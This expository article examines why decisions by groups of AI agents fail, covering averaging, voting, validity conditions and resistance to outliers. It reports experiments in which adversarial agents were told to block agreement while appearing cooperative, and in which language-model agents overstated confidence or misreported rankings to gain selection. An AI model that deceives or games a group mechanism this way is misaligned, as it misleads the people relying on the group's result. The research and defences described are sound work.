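# Why consensus among AI agents fails: averaged preferences, adversarial agents and drifting opinions

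## What a group of AI agents is asked to agree on

Multi-agent consensus is the problem of getting several AI programs to settle on one decision, such as a number, a choice among options or an answer to a question. It arises whenever engineers give a task to a group of programs and need a single result. They can collect a report from each program and combine the reports with a formula or a vote, or they can let the programs exchange messages until they agree. Both methods can fail. One extreme report can pull an average away from all the other reports, a program can misstate its preferences, a discussion can run on without a decision, and a whole group can agree on something false. Much of the theory predates language models and comes from the study of voting, from statistics, and from research on computer networks that have to keep working when some machines fail. Most of the experiments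 with language models date from 2025 and 2026.

### Agents, and systems that use several of them

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent from a bare large language model (a program that produces text in response to text) by its ability to plan, use tools such as a search engine, and keep some memory from one exchange to the next. That memory may be short; in the paper's experiments, an agent could look back over at most two turns of the conversation. For a group decision, it also matters that an agent holds a position, reads the other agents' messages and can revise its position in response.

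Commercial systems of this kind already exist. *Multi Agent*, SpaceXSI's documentation for one version of the Grok model, describes groups of 4 or 16 agents that discuss a user's query before a leader agent writes the answer. By default the user receives only the leader's output, so they may not be able to tell whether the agents all supported the answer or were divided.

OpenAI offers a different arrangement, in which a root agent splits a task into parts, hands them to subagents (three at a time by default) and assembles the results. This is mostly division of labour, since subagents working on separate parts have little to agree about. Agreement becomes an issue when their findings conflict. In OpenAI's sample request, the user asks for three agents to review the same software change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests, and then for a single review that reconciles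 any conflicting findings.

Some designs don't require the agents to agree. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a Model Council mode that gives the same question to a GPT agent and a Claude agent, keeps both reports whole, and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge. The human reader then chooses. This works for research reports, but not for decisions that need a single result to act on, such as a budget limit or a meeting time.

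### Three kinds of input

Each agent submits a position on a scale, a set of scores or rankings, or an answer to a factual question.

A group of agents can be asked to agree on a position on a scale, represented by a number. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave each honest agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one number. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) used the same range. Neither experiment gave the honest agents a reason to prefer one number over another. This isolates the ability to agree, but the results tell us little about agents that want different things.

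Agents may be asked to compare options by scoring or ranking them. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes the programmer Andrej Karpathy on a small tool of that name, in which several models answer a question and rank one another's answers, and a "Chairman" model then produces the final response. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), evaluator agents score the candidate answers and the system combines the scores. Kaesberg and colleagues tried several ballots on the same kind of task: one vote per agent, a full ranking, approval of any number of options, and up to 25 points to divide among the options. The form of the ballot affected the results. Under approval voting, the agents often approved everything, and 59% of the discussions ended without a decision because the options kept tying.

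An answer to a factual question differs from both because it can be right or wrong. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that answer a mathematical problem with 17, 17 and 13, where 13 is correct. The average is about 15.7, which no agent proposed and which is also wrong. Averaging makes sense for a spending limit, where a value between two proposals is a compromise, but a value halfway between a right and a wrong answer is usually wrong too.

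An agent's stated preference is what it reports wanting, whether as a number, a set of scores, a ranking or a vote. This may differ from what it actually wants.

### Seven agents and a spending cap

Suppose seven agents, each acting for a different team, have to set one shared spending cap on a scale from 0 to 100. Each agent has an ideal cap and likes any other cap less the further it is from that ideal. The seven ideals are 40, 44, 46, 48, 50, 52 and 56, and for now every agent reports its ideal truthfully.

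Two obvious ways to turn the seven reports into one cap are to take their mean or their median. The mean is their sum divided by their number, and the median is the middle report when they are sorted. *Distribution Statistics*, a page of definitions from the United States Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), illustrates the mean with the numbers 2, 4 and 12, which add up to 18 and so have a mean of 6. Their median is 4. For the spending cap, both rules give 48. The reports add up to 336, which divided by 7 is 48, and the fourth report in order is also 48.

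A cap of 48 is a reasonable compromise because no agent ends up more than 8 points from its ideal. Raising it to 50 would leave the three agents with ideals of 50, 52 and 56 each 2 points better off and the other four each 2 points worse off, so the proposal would lose a vote by four to three. The mean and the median are both 48 because the ideals lie evenly on either side of it. They differ when the reports are lopsided. NIST, the American standards institute, explains in its statistics handbook that extreme values distort the mean but not the median, which depends only on the order of the values.

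### Combining once, or discussing over rounds

Once the agents have reported honestly, a single calculation of the mean or the median can settle the decision. A procedure that turns reports into a decision is called an aggregation rule, and majority vote is another example. The agents can instead discuss the decision in rounds. In each round, every agent reads the others' latest positions and then updates or repeats its own, until they all agree or time runs out. The agent with an ideal of 40 might move to 45 after hearing the others' reasons, and the agent with an ideal of 56 might come down to 50.

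Existing systems often mix the two. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most of them decide by majority vote, by a judge or by consensus, and a vote or a judge's ruling commonly follows discussion. Kaesberg and colleagues, for instance, let their agents talk for three turns before any vote. In their consensus versions, the agents said after each message whether they agreed with it, and the discussion ended once more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed, depending on the version.

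Which works better for factual questions depends on the task and the model. With a small language model from 2024, Kaesberg and colleagues found that voting beat consensus by about 13 points on average over three tests of reasoning, while consensus beat voting by about 3 points on tests of knowledge. The 13 points are less general than they look. The gap was 26 points on a set of murder mysteries, 13 on reading comprehension, and practically nothing on the remaining test. *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison on legal questions, found that the size of the model mattered: consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, and voting did better with models of about 8 billion, whose agents tended to adopt the first or most popular line of argument even when it was flawed. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and a rough measure of its size.)

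These comparisons use questions with known answers, so the experimenters could count correct responses. Nobody can mark a spending cap of 48 right or wrong this way, so judging it requires other tests.

### Agreement, validity and termination

Computer scientists worked out such tests long before language models, for networks in which some machines may fail or send false messages. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual three. An honest agent is one that follows the agreed procedure and reports what it actually holds. Agreement means that no two honest agents decide on different values. Termination means that every honest agent eventually decides. Validity limits which values are acceptable, based on what the honest agents proposed.

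Each of the three can fail while the other two hold:

- Six agents finish with a cap of 48 and the seventh finishes with 50. All have decided, and each on a value that some honest agent proposed, but there is no single cap (agreement fails).
- Every agent follows a built-in instruction to choose 100 whatever anyone proposes. They all decide, and on the same value, but it has nothing to do with what they wanted (validity fails).
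- The agents exchange proposals for ever and none of them commits to one. No two have decided differently and none has decided on an unacceptable value, because none has decided at all (termination fails).

A validity test is needed to rule out procedures like the one with the built-in 100. Civit and colleagues point out that a procedure can easily satisfy agreement and termination by always returning a preset value, but that such a procedure is useless. Defining what validity should require is harder, and the literature contains many versions. Some of these would allow very different caps for the seven agents.

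| Version of validity | Requirement | Caps it admits in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | If all honest agents propose the same value, they decide on that value | Anything from 0 to 100, because the proposals differ |
| Correct-proposal | The decision is a value that some honest agent proposed | 40, 44, 46, 48, 50, 52 or 56 |
| Convex-hull | The decision lies between the lowest and the highest honest proposal | Anything from 40 to 56 |
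| Median | The decision lies close to the median of the honest proposals | Values near 48 |

Strong validity doesn't restrict the outcome when a group starts out divided, so it allows even the built-in 100. Correct-proposal validity suits a choice among distinct options that can't sensibly be mixed, such as job candidates, but it can be too strict for a number. If the highest ideal were 57 instead of 56, the mean would be about 48.1. Correct-proposal validity would reject that value because no agent proposed it, though few people would object to it as a cap. Convex-hull validity allows it because it accepts any value from the lowest to the highest that honest agents hold.

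Experiments differ in what they count as consensus, so readers need to check which definition each one uses. Berdoz and colleagues count a "valid consensus" only if all honest agents hold the same number and an honest agent started with that number as its proposal. They record "no consensus" if the agents have not voted to stop within 50 rounds. Anand and Pappas use "valid consensus" whenever all honest agents end with the same number, wherever it came from. If all the agents drifted to a number that none of them had proposed, the run would meet Anand and Pappas's definition but not that of Berdoz and colleagues. In the plain sense, consensus means only that all honest agents hold the same value, whether or not that value is acceptable.

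Even a decision that passes all three tests can be wrong. In the example from Ruan and colleagues, two of the three agents made an arithmetic mistake and answered 17. If the third agent had given in, the group would have agreed, finished on time, and chosen an answer that an honest agent had proposed. Instead, the agents compared their reasoning and one of the two found its error. The answers became 13, 17 and 13, which ended the majority for 17 after one round.

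Ruan and colleagues therefore replace the validity test with one about quality. The group's output must be at least as good as the best of the answers that members of some majority of the group would give alone. They also drop the demand for strict agreement and ask only that later outputs be no worse than earlier ones. These requirements are closer to what users of such systems want, but they depend on a function that measures the quality of any answer, which Ruan and colleagues define as inaccessible to the agents. The agents therefore can't check whether they are right as directly as they can check whether they agree.

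### Four kinds of troublesome agent

So far the seven agents have known what they wanted and reported truthfully. An agent can fail to do either in several ways, and these need different remedies.

Like the agents that answered 17, a mistaken agent believes its wrong answer and isn't trying to mislead anyone. A good argument may correct it, but *L-MAD* warns that a single incorrect agent can derail a discussion.

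A strategic agent misreports its preference to bring the result closer to what it wants. The agent whose ideal cap is 56 might report 100, hoping to pull the mean upwards. Agents can also misreport their preferences when they vote. Kaesberg and colleagues mention voters who back a less preferred but more viable option to block one they dislike. A strategic agent still wants a decision, preferably one near its ideal.

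A stubborn agent may be truthful. It reports 40 because it wants 40, and it keeps reporting 40 no matter how many rounds the others spend trying to persuade it. This does no harm if someone takes the median once, because the agent's report is only one of seven. But if the discussion ends only when all agree, the others must accept 40 or the talks fail.

An adversarial agent tries to steer the group or stop it from deciding. Computer scientists call such an agent Byzantine if it may send anything, including different messages to different agents. The name comes from an allegory about generals who have to agree on a plan although some are unreliable. In experiments, researchers create adversarial agents by telling them how to behave. Berdoz and colleagues told theirs to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, and to invent public reasons for their proposals, though each had to send the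 same message to everyone. Anand and Pappas told some to push the numbers up and others to push them down, so that the honest agents would split. Theorists have derived exact limits on how many such agents a group can withstand.

An agent that reports 100 may have misread the scale, may be exaggerating, may really want 100 and refuse to move, or may want to wreck the decision, and the number alone doesn't show which. The reason still affects the tests, because mistaken and stubborn agents count as honest. If the agent with the highest ideal misread the scale and sincerely held 90, the honest range would run from 40 to 90, and a cap of 85 would satisfy convex-hull validity even though the other six agents all wanted 52 or less.

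## Collecting preferences that can be combined: scales, compromises and exaggeration

The seven agents that set a spending cap all report an amount on the same scale, so a 48 means the same from each of them. Scores and rankings lack this advantage. Even honest agents can submit ones that don't combine into a sensible result, and agents that know the rule for combining them can exaggerate to get their way.

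### Scores without a common unit

Suppose three agents score two suppliers, A and B, from 0 to 10. Two of them give A a 6 and B a 5. The third gives A a 0 and B a 10. The mean score is 4 for A and about 6.7 for B, so B wins, although two of the three agents prefer A.

That may be the right outcome if the first two agents hardly care which supplier they get and A would be useless to the third. But the scores would look the same if the third agent used the whole scale while the others stayed near the middle. Scores from different agents have no common unit. If an agent doubled all its scores, its ranking and choices would stay the same, but it would count for twice as much in the group's mean. An agent's choices between gambles show how large one gap between options is compared with another, but not how its gaps compare with another agent's.

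A common remedy is to rescale each agent's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. The first two agents now give A a 1 and B a 0, and the third does the reverse. With only two options, rescaling amounts to a majority vote, so A wins with a mean of 0.67 to B's 0.33. Rescaling stops an agent from gaining influence by using larger numbers, but it also removes real differences in how much the agents care. An agent that A would ruin counts for as much as one with a slight preference.

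With more than two options, rescaling preserves some of the intensity of each agent's preferences, because an option halfway between an agent's worst and best gets 0.5. The result then depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a supplier C is added and all three agents score it 0. The first two agents' rescaled scores become 1 for A, 0.83 for B and 0 for C, while the third agent's become 1 for B and 0 for A and C. B now wins with a mean of 0.89, against 0.67 for A. Whoever added C changed the decision, even though no agent wants C or has changed its mind about A and B.

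Kaesberg and colleagues gave each agent a ballot with 25 points to divide, which has a similar effect because it fixes each agent's total instead of its range. No formula can recover how much the third agent cares. It helps to ask for amounts in a concrete unit, such as money or hours of work. If one agent reports that supplier A would take its team 40 extra hours and another reports 3, the two numbers can be added, and someone may be able to check them.

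### Averages that nobody wants

A common unit doesn't guarantee that the average is a good decision. Suppose a group of agents is steering a vehicle that is approaching an obstacle. Half of them would pass it one metre to the left and half one metre to the right. If these positions are −1 and +1, their mean is 0, which is a collision. The usual median for an even number of reports, halfway between the two middle ones, is also 0. This result satisfies convex-hull validity because it lies between two honest proposals, but it violates correct-proposal validity because no agent proposed it. A vote between left and right would avoid the collision whichever side won.

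The spending cap differs because each agent has one ideal cap and likes others less the further they are from it, whether higher or lower. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. An agent that wants to pass an obstacle on the left likes positions less the closer they are to the obstacle, but likes them more again on the far side. Anyone who plans to average the reports should first find out whether the agents would accept the values in between.

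Averaging can also work poorly when the numbers are weights in a formula. In the Moral Machine project, researchers asked millions of people which of two harmful outcomes a self-driving car should choose. Others then proposed describing each person's answers with a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, and averaging the lists. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out the consequences for a population of two groups, each of whose members all share the same list. They treat a list as an arrow and consider only its direction, which is enough to determine which of two outcomes scores higher.

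Even when everyone reports honestly, averaging the weights lets a minority prevail in less than its share of the cases on which the groups disagree, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. In this model, a minority of 25% whose arrow is at right angles to the majority's prevails in about 20% of the disputed cases. If the angle is 150 degrees, it prevails in only about 9%.

### Majorities that go in circles

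Rankings avoid the problem of units, since each agent reports only an order. They bring a different problem. Three agents rank three options as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | B | C |
| Agent 2 | B | C | A |
| Agent 3 | C | A | B |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority preference is circular. If the group votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C and then puts the winner against A, A wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result, even though every agent votes honestly and has a consistent ranking.

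The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever way of counting removes this kind of difficulty altogether. His theorem concerns procedures that turn the rankings of two or more agents (a finite number of them) into one group ranking of three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives the conditions under these names:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for any coherent rankings that the agents may have.
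- Social ordering: the result is always an ordering of the options, never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every agent ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single agent whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

No procedure satisfies all five. Pairwise majority voting satisfies the other four but can produce a cycle. A procedure that gives each option points for its place in each ranking never produces a cycle, but it breaks independence, because an agent can change the order of two options by moving a third up or down in its ranking. Rescaled scores contain more information than rankings, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they have a closely related weakness, as the example of the supplier that nobody wanted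 showed.

Arrow's theorem rules out a guarantee for all possible sets of rankings, but a group whose preferences have some structure, such as being single-peaked, may be safe. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no way of lining up the three options makes all three rankings in the circle single-peaked. Whichever option we place in the middle is some agent's last choice, whereas an agent with single-peaked preferences always prefers the middle option to at least one of the ends. If the preferences are single-peaked and the number of agents is odd, the median ideal beats every other value in a majority vote, as 48 beat 50 in the spending cap example.

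### When nobody names the rule

Different rules can give different results from the same honest reports, so someone has to choose the rule. People who ask a language model to find a joint decision may not realise that they have left this choice to the model. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) studied tasks in which two users rated five options and a model recommended one. Du concentrated on cases where two familiar rules give different results: choosing the option with the highest total rating, and choosing the option with the highest rating from its less satisfied user (known as least misery).

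In one of these cases, the first user rated the five options 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second rated them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. The third option has the highest sum (10), but the first user gave it only 1. The fourth has a sum of only 8, but both users gave it a 4, so it wins under least misery. When the users told the models to choose a reasonable method themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended the third option and Claude Sonnet 5 the fourth. If each user's ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the fourth option would also have the highest sum, about 1.29 against 1.25 for the third.

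Du tested 600 such conflicts with invented ratings and 600 with real film ratings. When the request didn't mention a rule, the three models still recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases. The table shows how often they recommended the option with the highest sum. Nearly all their other recommendations were the least-misery option. The last column comes from a separate test on 250 of the conflicts with invented ratings, in which Du gave each model the same request twice.

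| Model | Highest sum, invented ratings | Highest sum, film ratings | Different choice on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% | 10.0% |

The models don't seem to have a fixed rule, since GPT's share of highest-sum choices fell by 40 points when the ratings came from films. The differences aren't explained by an inability to calculate, because the models chose the correct option in all 1,500 trials when Du told them which rule to apply. When the users said that they wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models almost never chose for them. Instead, they explained which option each approach would select and asked which approach to use. The tasks were small, with two users and explicit ratings, but they suggest naming the rule or asking the model to show where the rules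 give different results.

Researchers have also deliberately let a model choose the rule. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, trained two small models on people's judgments of how fair, satisfying and agreeable various group recommendations were. Their system applies six rules, including the sum and least misery, and uses the one whose result has the best predicted judgments. In a study with 284 people, its recommendations got the highest average score for perceived group consensus. The participants judged restaurant choices for groups with fictitious ratings, so they had no stake in the result and no reason to game the system. Strategic agents would have a reason, because their scores would affect both which rule the system uses and the result under that rule.

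### Exaggeration under the mean and the median

If all seven agents report their ideal caps honestly, the mean is 48, which is 8 points below the ideal of the agent that wants 56. If that agent reports 100 while the others stay honest, the sum rises from 336 to 380 and the cap from 48 to 54.3. The agent is now less than 2 points from its ideal, while the agent with an ideal of 40 is more than 14 points from its own. To get exactly 56, the exaggerating agent would need to report 112, which the scale doesn't allow.

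The same exaggeration does not change the median. The reports are now 40, 44, 46, 48, 50, 52 and 100, and the fourth is still 48.

Economists call a rule strategy-proof if no agent can get a result it likes better by misreporting, whatever the others report. For an odd number of agents with single-peaked preferences, the median is strategy-proof. The proof starts with any one of the seven agents and sorts the other six reports from lowest to highest. L is the third of these reports and H is the fourth. If the agent reports a value below L, the median of all seven is L. If it reports a value above H, the median is H. If it reports anything in between, the median is its own report. The agent can therefore only obtain a cap between L and H.

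An honest report gives the agent the best cap in that range. If its ideal lies between L and H, it gets its ideal. If its ideal is above H, it gets H, and every other cap in the range is further from its ideal. Similarly, if its ideal is below L, it gets L, the closest cap available. For the agent with an ideal of 56, L is 46 and H is 48, so an honest report gives it 48, and no other report could give it a higher cap.

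This argument holds whether or not the other agents are honest, and the agent doesn't need to know what they will report. Forming an alliance doesn't help either. To raise the cap above 48, at least one agent with an ideal of 48 or less would have to report more than 48, and that agent would like the new cap less.

With an even number of agents, the median is usually defined as the midpoint of the two middle reports, which again lets agents gain by exaggerating. If two agents have ideals of 40 and 60, the midpoint is 50, and the second agent can move it to 60 by reporting 80. The group can avoid this by always taking the lower of the two middle reports, or always the higher.

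The median belongs to a larger family of rules. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) considered rules under which each agent reports only its ideal value. He showed that if such a rule is strategy-proof, treats all agents alike and never chooses a value when another would suit everyone better, it must take the median of the agents' reports and a set of fixed ballots. For seven agents there are six fixed ballots. If three are at 0 and three at 100, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median. If all six are at 0, the result is the lowest report, which might suit a group that wants to spend only what every member accepts. The group has to set these ballots before it sees the reports.

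The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far a report lies from the middle. But this also means agents can't report how much the outcome matters to them. If a cap of 48 would ruin the agent with an ideal of 56, and the others would barely notice a higher cap, that agent would have to bargain for a concession. The proof also assumes that each agent wants a cap near its ideal, which isn't true of an agent that wants to block any decision. Strategy-proofness also doesn't determine a rule's breakdown point, the smallest share of bad reports that can push the result arbitrarily far.

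### Why votes on options stay open to manipulation

The proof for the median depends on having a scale. For choices among unrelated options, such as job candidates, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem in the 1970s that applies when agents may have any rankings, at least three options can win, and the rule always selects a single winner without using chance. Under these conditions, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, which always choose the favourite of one particular agent.

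A simple vote shows the sort of manipulation that the theorem makes unavoidable. Seven agents are choosing between A, B and C, and the group settles ties in favour of A. Three agents vote for A and three for B. The seventh prefers C, then B, then A. If it votes honestly for C, the tie between A and B goes to A, its last choice. If it votes for B instead, B wins by four to three. A different voting method would stop this manipulation, but some set of rankings would give some agent a reason to misreport under that method too.

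There are a few ways around the theorem. If preferences are single-peaked, the median is strategy-proof. So is a majority vote between two options, because voting for the option one likes less can only help it win. The group can also use a random rule, such as one discussed by Feffer and colleagues that picks one agent at random and adopts its report. No agent can gain from lying, since its report matters only when it is picked, and a minority of 25% gets its way a quarter of the time. But any single draw can produce an extreme result. For the spending cap, the rule would replace the compromise of 48 with a one-in-seven chance of each ideal from 40 to 56.

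### When every agent exaggerates

When reports are averaged, the other agents can exaggerate too. Once the agent with an ideal of 56 has reported 100, the agent with an ideal of 40 can undo most of the effect by reporting 0, which lowers the cap from 54.3 to 48.6. Any agent whose ideal differs from the current mean has a reason to exaggerate in the direction of its ideal.

The reports can settle at 0, 0, 0, 36, 100, 100 and 100, and their mean is again 48. The agents with ideals of 40, 44 and 46 would like a lower cap but already report 0, and those with ideals of 50, 52 and 56 would like a higher one but already report 100. The agent with an ideal of 48 has exactly what it wants. Since no agent can improve its result by changing its own report, the reports form an equilibrium.

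Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that this pattern is general. When agents have single-peaked preferences on a scale with fixed ends, averaging their reports always has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium gives the same result. Agents whose ideal lies above the result report the top of the scale, and those whose ideal lies below it report the bottom. Only an agent whose ideal equals the result may report something in between.

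They also found a formula for the result. For seven equal agents on a scale from 0 to 100, it is the median of thirteen numbers, made up of the seven ideals and six evenly spaced values (14.3, 28.6, 42.9, 57.1, 71.4 and 85.7). Here the median is 48. The six values serve as Moulin's fixed ballots. The group could therefore ask for honest ideals, apply the formula itself and get the same cap, without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate.

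The result doesn't always hold as well as it does here. Suppose the seven ideals were 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. Honest reports would give a mean of 8. In equilibrium, six agents report 0, the agent with an ideal of 11 reports 77, and the cap is 11. One agent out of seven can move the mean by up to 14.3 points, and with ideals this low that is enough for the agent with the highest ideal to get exactly the cap it prefers.

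The ends of the scale also affect the outcome. If the original seven agents could report at most 60, the equilibrium cap would be 44 instead of 48, even though the scale would still include all their ideals. Renault and Trannoy connect such limits to real tax systems. In Spain and Italy, taxpayers can direct a limited share of their income tax to the church, and the total the church receives is in effect a weighted average of their choices.

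Even when exaggeration barely changes the cap, the reports no longer show what the agents want. A report of 0 could come from an agent with an ideal of 40 or one with an ideal of 5. The reports suggest a group split between two extremes, although the real ideals lie within 16 points of one another. They will mislead anyone who uses them to identify outliers or decide whether the group needs to talk. The equilibrium also depends on all voters knowing one another's preferences, as Renault and Trannoy assume. The agent with an ideal of 48 can work out that it should report 36 only if it can predict that the others' reports will add up to 300.

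Using the mean can give a minority some influence where the median gives it none. If four agents want a cap of 0 and three want 100, the median is 0, while the mean is 42.9. Renault and Trannoy see this as a possible advantage in divided societies. Feffer and colleagues reached a bleaker conclusion about averaging lists of weights. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report a list that cancels its influence and makes the average point in exactly the direction the majority wants. In any stable outcome without random choices, the majority therefore prevails in every disputed case, and sometimes no such outcome exists. The two results differ because the scale for the cap has fixed limits. Four agents that want 0 and already report 0 cannot go lower to offset the other three, whereas a majority in Feffer and colleagues' model can always shift the direction of its list a little further.

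### Confidence reports that decide who gets selected

Language-model agents might not exaggerate, because they may not notice the incentive or act on it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with reports of confidence in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. In many systems, each agent submits a piece of work with a probability that the work is right or relevant, and a coordinator passes on only the work with the highest reported confidence. An agent that wants its work used therefore has a reason to overstate its confidence.

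The experiment used 200 web-search queries, each with six agents and places for two. The agents ran on three models, two from the Qwen3 family and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The experimenters fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the agent to report its confidence again under different stated payoffs. One version of the request was neutral, to show how much the reports vary without any incentive. The neutral reports still differed considerably from the initial confidence, by an average of 0.185 on a scale from 0 to 1.

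When the agents benefited from being selected, they reported confidence 0.218 higher than in their neutral reports. The experimenters counted some agents as able to cross the selection cutoff by raising their reported confidence, and 95.8% of those agents did so.

A traditional defence is to score each report against what turns out to be true. In this experiment, the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the work was relevant and 0 if it wasn't. An agent minimises its expected penalty by reporting its real belief. If it believes its work has a 60% chance of being relevant, its expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.25 for reporting 0.7, so this exaggeration adds only 0.01.

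That small margin is the weakness, because the penalty for exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration. A small exaggeration is penalized very little, but it can be enough to move an agent from rejected to selected. If selection is worth b to the agent, the score has weight w, and the agent needs to exaggerate by d to be selected, then exaggerating benefits the agent whenever b is greater than w × d². With w = 1 and b = 0.04, exaggerating is worthwhile whenever d is less than 0.2. A heavier penalty narrows this range but never eliminates it. This fits the experiment, in which scoring reduced the rise in confidence to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents still crossed the cutoff.

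Zhou and colleagues then added compensation, which takes back the benefit that agents get from selection, so that only the score influences their reports. They tested compensation alone and combined with a charge for the value that an agent's selection takes from the others. In these tests, the agents could use a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report, but they still chose the report themselves.

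| Payoff rule, with the tool | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring only | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Scoring and compensation | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Scoring, compensation and the extra charge | 0.014 | 0.8% |

More agents crossed the cutoff with scoring only than in the test without the tool. Agents that can calculate their payoffs accurately may therefore be more dangerous under a flawed rule, although the two tests differ in other ways.

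Compensation worked because the experimenters knew exactly how much selection was worth. When they misjudged the benefit by 5% in a simulation, compensation alone led to the correct selection in only about 15% of cases. Adding the extra charge raised this to 46.5%. A real agent may also work for someone who gains from its selection in ways the coordinator can't see, and neither version accounts for that gain. Scoring also needs an outcome that the coordinator can check later, such as whether a document was relevant, but no outcome can show whether an agent's ideal cap is really 56.

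### Honest and dishonest rankings

When preferences can't be checked against an outcome, agents need a rule under which reporting them honestly is each agent's best strategy. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) examines whether language-model agents respond to such rules. Matching differs from consensus because each agent ends up with its own partner instead of a shared decision. But the experimenters gave every agent its true ranking, so they could see directly whether it reported a different one.

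In each trial, five agents playing job seekers, students or parents submitted rankings of five companies, schools or nurseries. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 trials for each combination of rule, story, model and set of preferences. All agents knew one another's true preferences, which made it as easy as possible to lie successfully.

The rules differ in whether an honest ranking can hurt the agent that submits it. Under deferred acceptance, job seekers apply to their favourite company, and each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and a company can still drop its provisional applicant for one it prefers. An agent therefore loses nothing by trying its favourite first. Under the Boston rule, named after the city's former school admissions system, every acceptance is final. An agent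 rejected by a popular favourite may find its second choice already taken, so it may do better by ranking a safer option first.

Most of the agents behaved as the theory predicts. In the two sets of preferences that can be compared with an earlier experiment on people, the agents reported honestly 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, against about 55% for people. Under a variant that gives applicants better matches but isn't strategy-proof, the rates were 87% for the agents and about 70% for people. Under a rule that lets agents choose in random order, where lying can't help, the agents reported honestly 99% to 100% of the time. Under the Boston rule, many agents misreported, and in the cases the experimenters examined, those that did often got a partner they liked better.

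Top trading cycles, a rule in which applicants in effect trade their priorities at different companies, is an exception. It is also strategy-proof, but Gemini's honesty rate under it was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the variant that isn't strategy-proof. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that agents may misunderstand complicated rules or reason themselves into pointless lies. GPT's agents were also less honest when the story cast them as job seekers than as students or parents, although the underlying problem was identical.

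The agents may have been honest so often partly because these rules are well known. The instructions didn't name the rules or mention that honesty was the best strategy, but the agents sometimes did both in their reasoning, presumably because the rules were described in their training data. An organisation that invents its own rule can't rely on agents already knowing it, even if the rule is strategy-proof. It can explain in the instructions why misreporting doesn't help, then assign ideals to the agents and test whether they report them honestly. The experiment also gives some reason to prefer a rule to open negotiation. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result, in which no two agents would both rather be matched with each other, in at least 86% of trials under every condition. When the agents negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners, the result was stable in at most 60% of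 trials under any condition.

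## Combining the reports when some are extreme or share an error

Many group decisions rest on an estimate. Before the seven agents set their spending cap, they might each estimate what next month's work will cost. That question has a right answer, unlike the choice of a cap. Suppose each estimate is typically off by 10, and the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. Many of the errors cancel when the group takes the mean, so the mean's typical error is 10 divided by the square root of 7, or about 3.8. With 28 agents it would be about 1.9.

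This benefit requires that no report be extreme, because a single extreme report can outweigh all the others. It also requires the errors to be independent, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. The median and similar rules limit the effect of extreme reports, though they have drawbacks. They don't correct shared errors, which are common among language models.

### What one extreme report can do

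Suppose six agents report caps of 40, 44, 46, 48, 50 and 52, and a seventh may report anything. Besides the mean and the median, the group could use a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. The table shows the cap under each rule, with the trimmed mean dropping one report at each end.

| Rule | Seventh agent reports 0 | Seventh agent reports 100 | Seventh agent reports 1,000 |
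|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 54.3 | 182.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.6 | 48 | 48 |
| Median | 46 | 48 | 48 |

On the scale from 0 to 100, the seventh agent can move the mean by more than 14 points, the trimmed mean by 2.4 and the median by 2. Only the limits of the scale protect the mean. Without them, a report of 1,000, perhaps from an agent that answered in the wrong currency, would raise the mean far above anything the other six proposed. Whichever rule is used, it makes sense to set limits in advance and reject any report outside them.

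### How many bad reports each rule can take

A single agent can push the mean of seven reports as far as it likes, because each unit added to its report adds a seventh of a unit to the mean. The mean's breakdown point, the smallest share of bad reports that can push the result arbitrarily far, is therefore 1/7.

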